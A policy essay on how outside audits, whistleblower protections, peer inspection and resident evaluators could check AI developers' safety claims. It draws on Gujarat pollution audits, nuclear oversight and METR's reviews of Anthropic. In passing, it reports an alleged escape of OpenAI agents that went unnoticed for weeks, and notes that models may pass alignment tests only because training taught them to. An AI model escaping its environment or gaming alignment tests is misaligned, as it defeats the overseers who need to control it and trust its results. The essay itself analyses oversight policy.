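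Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. More checks should help, but inspectors would still struggle to identify employers that disclose nothing, because hiring software leaves no trace that an outsider can see. Australian regulators, by contrast, can at least use satellite images to find land clearing that a landholder hasn't reported.

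A simple improvement would be to require every large employer to state each year whether it uses software to score applicants and, if it thinks the law doesn't apply, to explain why. British military lawyers already keep a similar record when they decide that an item needs no weapons review. Employers could still lie, but a false statement is much easier to prosecute than silence, and the staff who use the software would know the statement was false.

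### Can employees fill the gap?

Insiders such as Vladimir Pasechnik, the Biopreparat defector, have exposed failures that outside checks missed. There is also some statistical evidence from corporate fraud that employees help expose wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, 7%.

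In 82% of the cases where the name of the employee who exposed the fraud became known, that person was fired, resigned under pressure or had their job significantly changed. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to speak up. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where American law often gives them a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study also covers only frauds that someone discovered, so it doesn't measure how many employees stayed silent.

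SB 53 protects employees from retaliation but offers them no reward. Its special protection covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill also included contractors and unpaid advisers who did such work. Supporters of a narrow definition can argue that safety staff are most likely to understand a serious risk, and that wider protection could encourage leaks of trade secrets.

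Critics reply that other people may see the danger first. An engineer who maintains a company's servers might notice AI agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't. This concern is realistic, given California's allegation that OpenAI missed signs of its agents' escape for weeks. A contractor testing models might find a dangerous ability before any employee does. A federal bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect contractors as well as employees.

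The dispute matters most when a danger is serious but legal. An older California law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, so the server engineer could safely report that a company had broken SB 53. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a rule, but the engineer would have no such protection under the act. Many of the most worrying dangers may be legal because developers can write loose frameworks.

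Whistleblower protection also can't make anyone speak, as the apparent silence of Boeing's representatives about the slow simulator response suggests. Braithwaite proposed requiring compliance directors to report managers who overruled them, but under SB 53 an AI company employee who sees this happen can lawfully say nothing.

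## How much does outside verification add, and when does it fail?

When researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat stopped factories from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the dirtiest factories polluted less. This is probably the best evidence that outside verification can make a review duty work. But the auditors under the old system were outsiders too, and the regulator considered their reports useless.

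### The auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside firm to measure their air and water pollution three times a year. The firm sends its readings to the state's pollution board, which can take away the firm's licence for filing false readings. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average. The work should have cost about 40,000 rupees for a typical textile factory, so some auditors were probably inventing their numbers.

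Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. Their experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010 they put about half of the factories, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
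- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks.

Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked some factories that were still under the old rules. Auditors there had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56% of the rechecked readings were. The new rules cut that gap from 29 percentage points to about five.

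When the auditors cheated on soot and dust readings, they tended to report a figure just below the limit, which kept a factory out of trouble without making it look suspiciously clean.

| Soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecks | 19% | 14% |

Some false reporting clearly continued under the new rules, since auditors still found far more readings in that range than the engineers did.

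About six months after the last audits, the team measured pollution at the factories directly. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. That estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41), and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are given less weight. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

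The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up, while factories slightly over the limit still had little reason to. The same audits might have achieved nothing if the board had never punished anyone.

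### What caused the bias?

The experiment changed everything at once, so it can't show which part of the old system did the most damage. But it does rule out the explanation that Gujarat simply had bad auditors. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at factories that hadn't hired them.

Under the old rules, a factory could pick a lenient auditor and drop a strict one, and almost nobody checked the readings. Duflo and colleagues argue that fixing only one of these problems would not have helped much. An auditor who was paid more but never rechecked could go on inventing numbers, and one who faced rechecks but still needed the factory's business would have a reason to stay lenient.

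The evidence on the separate parts is weaker. Reported pollution jumped under the new rules just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. The rechecks were probably also a strong deterrent. If an auditor falsified readings at ten factories and each had a 20% chance of a recheck, the chance of at least one recheck would be about 89%.

The reform was also cheap. The researchers tentatively estimate that it cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Two years of data can't show whether the gains last, since auditors and the engineers who recheck their work might eventually collude.

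### How generously do governments grade themselves?

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among 196 states, require governments to prepare for disease outbreaks. Every year each government must score its own laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency planning. Since 2016 governments have also been able to invite outside experts to score many of the same things.

Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, compared the two sets of scores in 108 cases, from 93 states, where a country had both in the same year. On a scale of 0 to 100, governments scored themselves 13 points higher on average than the outside teams did. That is about two-thirds of a level, since each of the scale's five levels is worth 20 points.

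The gap shrank from 20 points in 2016–17 to 6 in 2022–23. Governments may have become more honest because they expected outsiders to check. But the World Health Organization (WHO) also rewrote both questionnaires to match more closely, and the earliest self-assessments did not use the five levels. So some of the original gap probably came from differences between the questionnaires. The researchers are WHO staff evaluating their own organisation's tools, so they had some interest in finding that the tools had improved.

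Outside evaluation is voluntary, so the governments that exaggerate the most may never invite a team. If so, the true average gap is larger than 13 points. The outside scores are also imperfect. They depend on who is on the team, and experts may demand proof that a system works where officials give themselves credit for having one.

More seriously, neither score clearly predicted how well countries coped with COVID-19. Many other things affected those outcomes, including how fully countries counted their deaths. Still, an outside team can confirm a country's score without showing that the score measures what matters in a pandemic.

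### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI developers have recently let outsiders check some of their claims about risk. METR, the evaluation group that introduced safety frameworks, published several reviews of Anthropic in 2026. The table compares four from October and November.

| Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, in the August risk report | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing | Risk was probably low, but the report was inadequate |
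| Automated AI research, in the same report | A private version and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Risk was low, but models may have crossed an early warning threshold |
| How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | Extensive internal data | Redacted most of the key evidence | Progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed |
| The model Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model itself and some company information | Could review and edit the text | A large step up, but unlikely to automate AI research fully |

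Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the misalignment review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

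This is much weaker reassurance than it first appears, because it stops applying as the models improve. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this limitation.

Access to examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But the review was fairly quick and relied only on Anthropic's own document, so METR could find weaknesses in the argument more easily than facts missing from the document.

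In November METR had much more information. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic's staff had the same data, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to warn investors.

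METR's earlier reviews had a more visible effect, at least on Anthropic's reports. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and Anthropic gave METR a revised version within weeks of the original. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on automated AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion, and again expected the company to revise the public version. Better reports are useful, but the reviews would substantively constrain Anthropic only if they changed what it built or released.

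### What readers couldn't see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the review that Anthropic redacted most heavily. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. METR had also negotiated the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is more than they know about most weapons reviews.

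But they can't check METR's reasoning. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. By contrast, the redactions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, left out little that was important to the report's conclusions.

### Is METR independent enough?

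In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to what employees have. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with bank supervision because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't send its supervisors away. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules that govern accountants would disqualify some METR staff from auditing Anthropic.

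METR publicly criticised several of Anthropic's reports in one year, which the old Gujarat auditors would have been unlikely to do to a client. METR (2026) did the Mythos 5.2 evaluation under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee to lose. But Anthropic still chose its evaluator and could edit the text, subject to METR's final approval. An evaluator that depends on a company for access may hesitate to offend it, even if it is unpaid.

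Few people outside the leading companies know enough to judge this work, and many of those experts have friends at the companies or might want a job there. Shortages of money and expertise limit outside checks in other fields too. In 2021, 184 governments filed health self-assessments, but outside teams completed only three evaluations between January 2021 and June 2022, partly because of the pandemic.

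### Reactor operators who inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the American companies that ran nuclear reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, using experts who were not independent of the industry.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other operators, who know what a well-run control room looks like. It watches people work, grades the plant and reports the result to the company's leadership. INPO also shares the grades with the heads of the other companies, so an executive with a poorly graded plant has to face the people whose opinion probably matters most to him.

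In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains why the companies put up with this. After Three Mile Island, they believed another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. Federal law also gives them a financial stake in one another's safety. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator has to contribute, up to a maximum that is now more than $150 million per reactor.

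The industry's mutual insurer, which the plant operators own, requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A company with a badly run plant therefore pays more for insurance before anything goes wrong.

INPO lacks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) power to close a reactor. Rees describes how INPO spent years pressing the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve it, with little success. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its top executives soon left. Peer pressure became much more effective once the regulator had acted.

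Reactors became more reliable. A typical American reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and by the 2000s the average was below one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators earned more from reactors that ran without interruption. Nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without INPO.

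The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002, during a crack inspection that the NRC had pressed for, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both visited the plant for years without catching the corrosion.

AI companies have less reason to help one another than the electricity companies that founded INPO did. Most of those companies had local monopolies, so they could share their methods without losing customers. OpenAI would take a much bigger risk by letting Anthropic's engineers inspect its training runs. AI companies do have some reason to help one another, since a catastrophe at one would probably bring strict laws for all. But a smaller failure at one company may just send its customers to another. AI companies also have no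 common insurer that charges more for bad practice, and no American regulator with the NRC's power to shut them down.

### Checking against an empty standard

A pollution auditor in Gujarat could compare a factory's soot with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and another engineer with the same equipment could repeat the measurement a week later. Health evaluators have a looser standard, but they at least have written descriptions of each level.

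In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI has nothing comparable for the risk of losing control of a model. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Models may do well on alignment tests only because their training taught them to pass. Companies don't usually make standardised claims that an outsider could prove wrong. Cotra thinks outside evaluators are valuable, but worries that people are talking about audits before there is anything definite to audit.

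METR's reviews support this. Its reviewers could say that Anthropic's report was inadequate, but they had no agreed test for measuring the risk. Their conclusion that the risk was low was a "best guess".

Evaluators can still check simpler facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, monitored the systems it said it did, or waited for approval before a release. These checks would not prove that a model was safe, but they would have been useful in the disputes over xAI and Google, where outsiders had to argue from press statements and benchmark scores.

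### Illinois and California

Illinois will be the first American state to require audits of AI developers. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues count Illinois among the states that California's SB 53 inspired, and think California too will need a stronger system of outside evaluation.

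An outside audit should make it riskier for a company to ignore its own framework. But Gujarat's old system also required yearly reports from outside firms, and the penalties for lying were severe on paper. If developers can choose their auditors, negotiate the fee and replace anyone too strict, Illinois may get similarly unreliable reports. The state could reduce that risk by assigning auditors itself and having a second team recheck some of their work.

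Annual audits are also slow for this industry. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after warning that the model might have reached its highest cybersecurity threshold. An auditor who visited once a year would probably have arrived after the release.

AB 1, a bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would deal with that problem by placing evaluators inside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". It would cover models trained with a tenth of the computing power that SB 53 requires, and it has sections on emergency shutdowns and a new state centre for AI preparedness. Its author is state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Its supporters include Attorney General Rob Bonta, and his department is a co-sponsor.

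Resident evaluators could watch managers make decisions and talk to the engineers involved. They might have noticed before Hugging Face did that OpenAI's agents had escaped. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant and moves them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

The nuclear inspectors, however, work for the government. An evaluator chosen and paid by the company would be more like Boeing's authorised representatives, who knew about the weaknesses of MCAS and apparently told only their employer. The evidence from Gujarat favours having the state assign evaluators and pay them from a fee on all developers. Evaluators would also need a duty to report serious problems to the state, whether or not the company agreed. Even then, California would have to find enough qualified people with no ties to the companies.

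A second bill, SB 27, introduced the same day by state senator Josh Becker, would give evaluators something more definite to check. It would limit the share of computing power that a developer can spend on AI research and set a minimum for spending on safety and security. Developers would also have to wait before using a new model to help with AI research. Mowshowitz supports both bills but calls SB 27 much more aggressive and expects good objections to its main provisions.

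An evaluator could check a waiting period from computer logs fairly easily. The spending rules would be harder to enforce, because a company could relabel ordinary research as safety work, and an evaluator would need to understand the research to challenge the label. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so limits on it could miss a company that finds a way to make faster progress with less.
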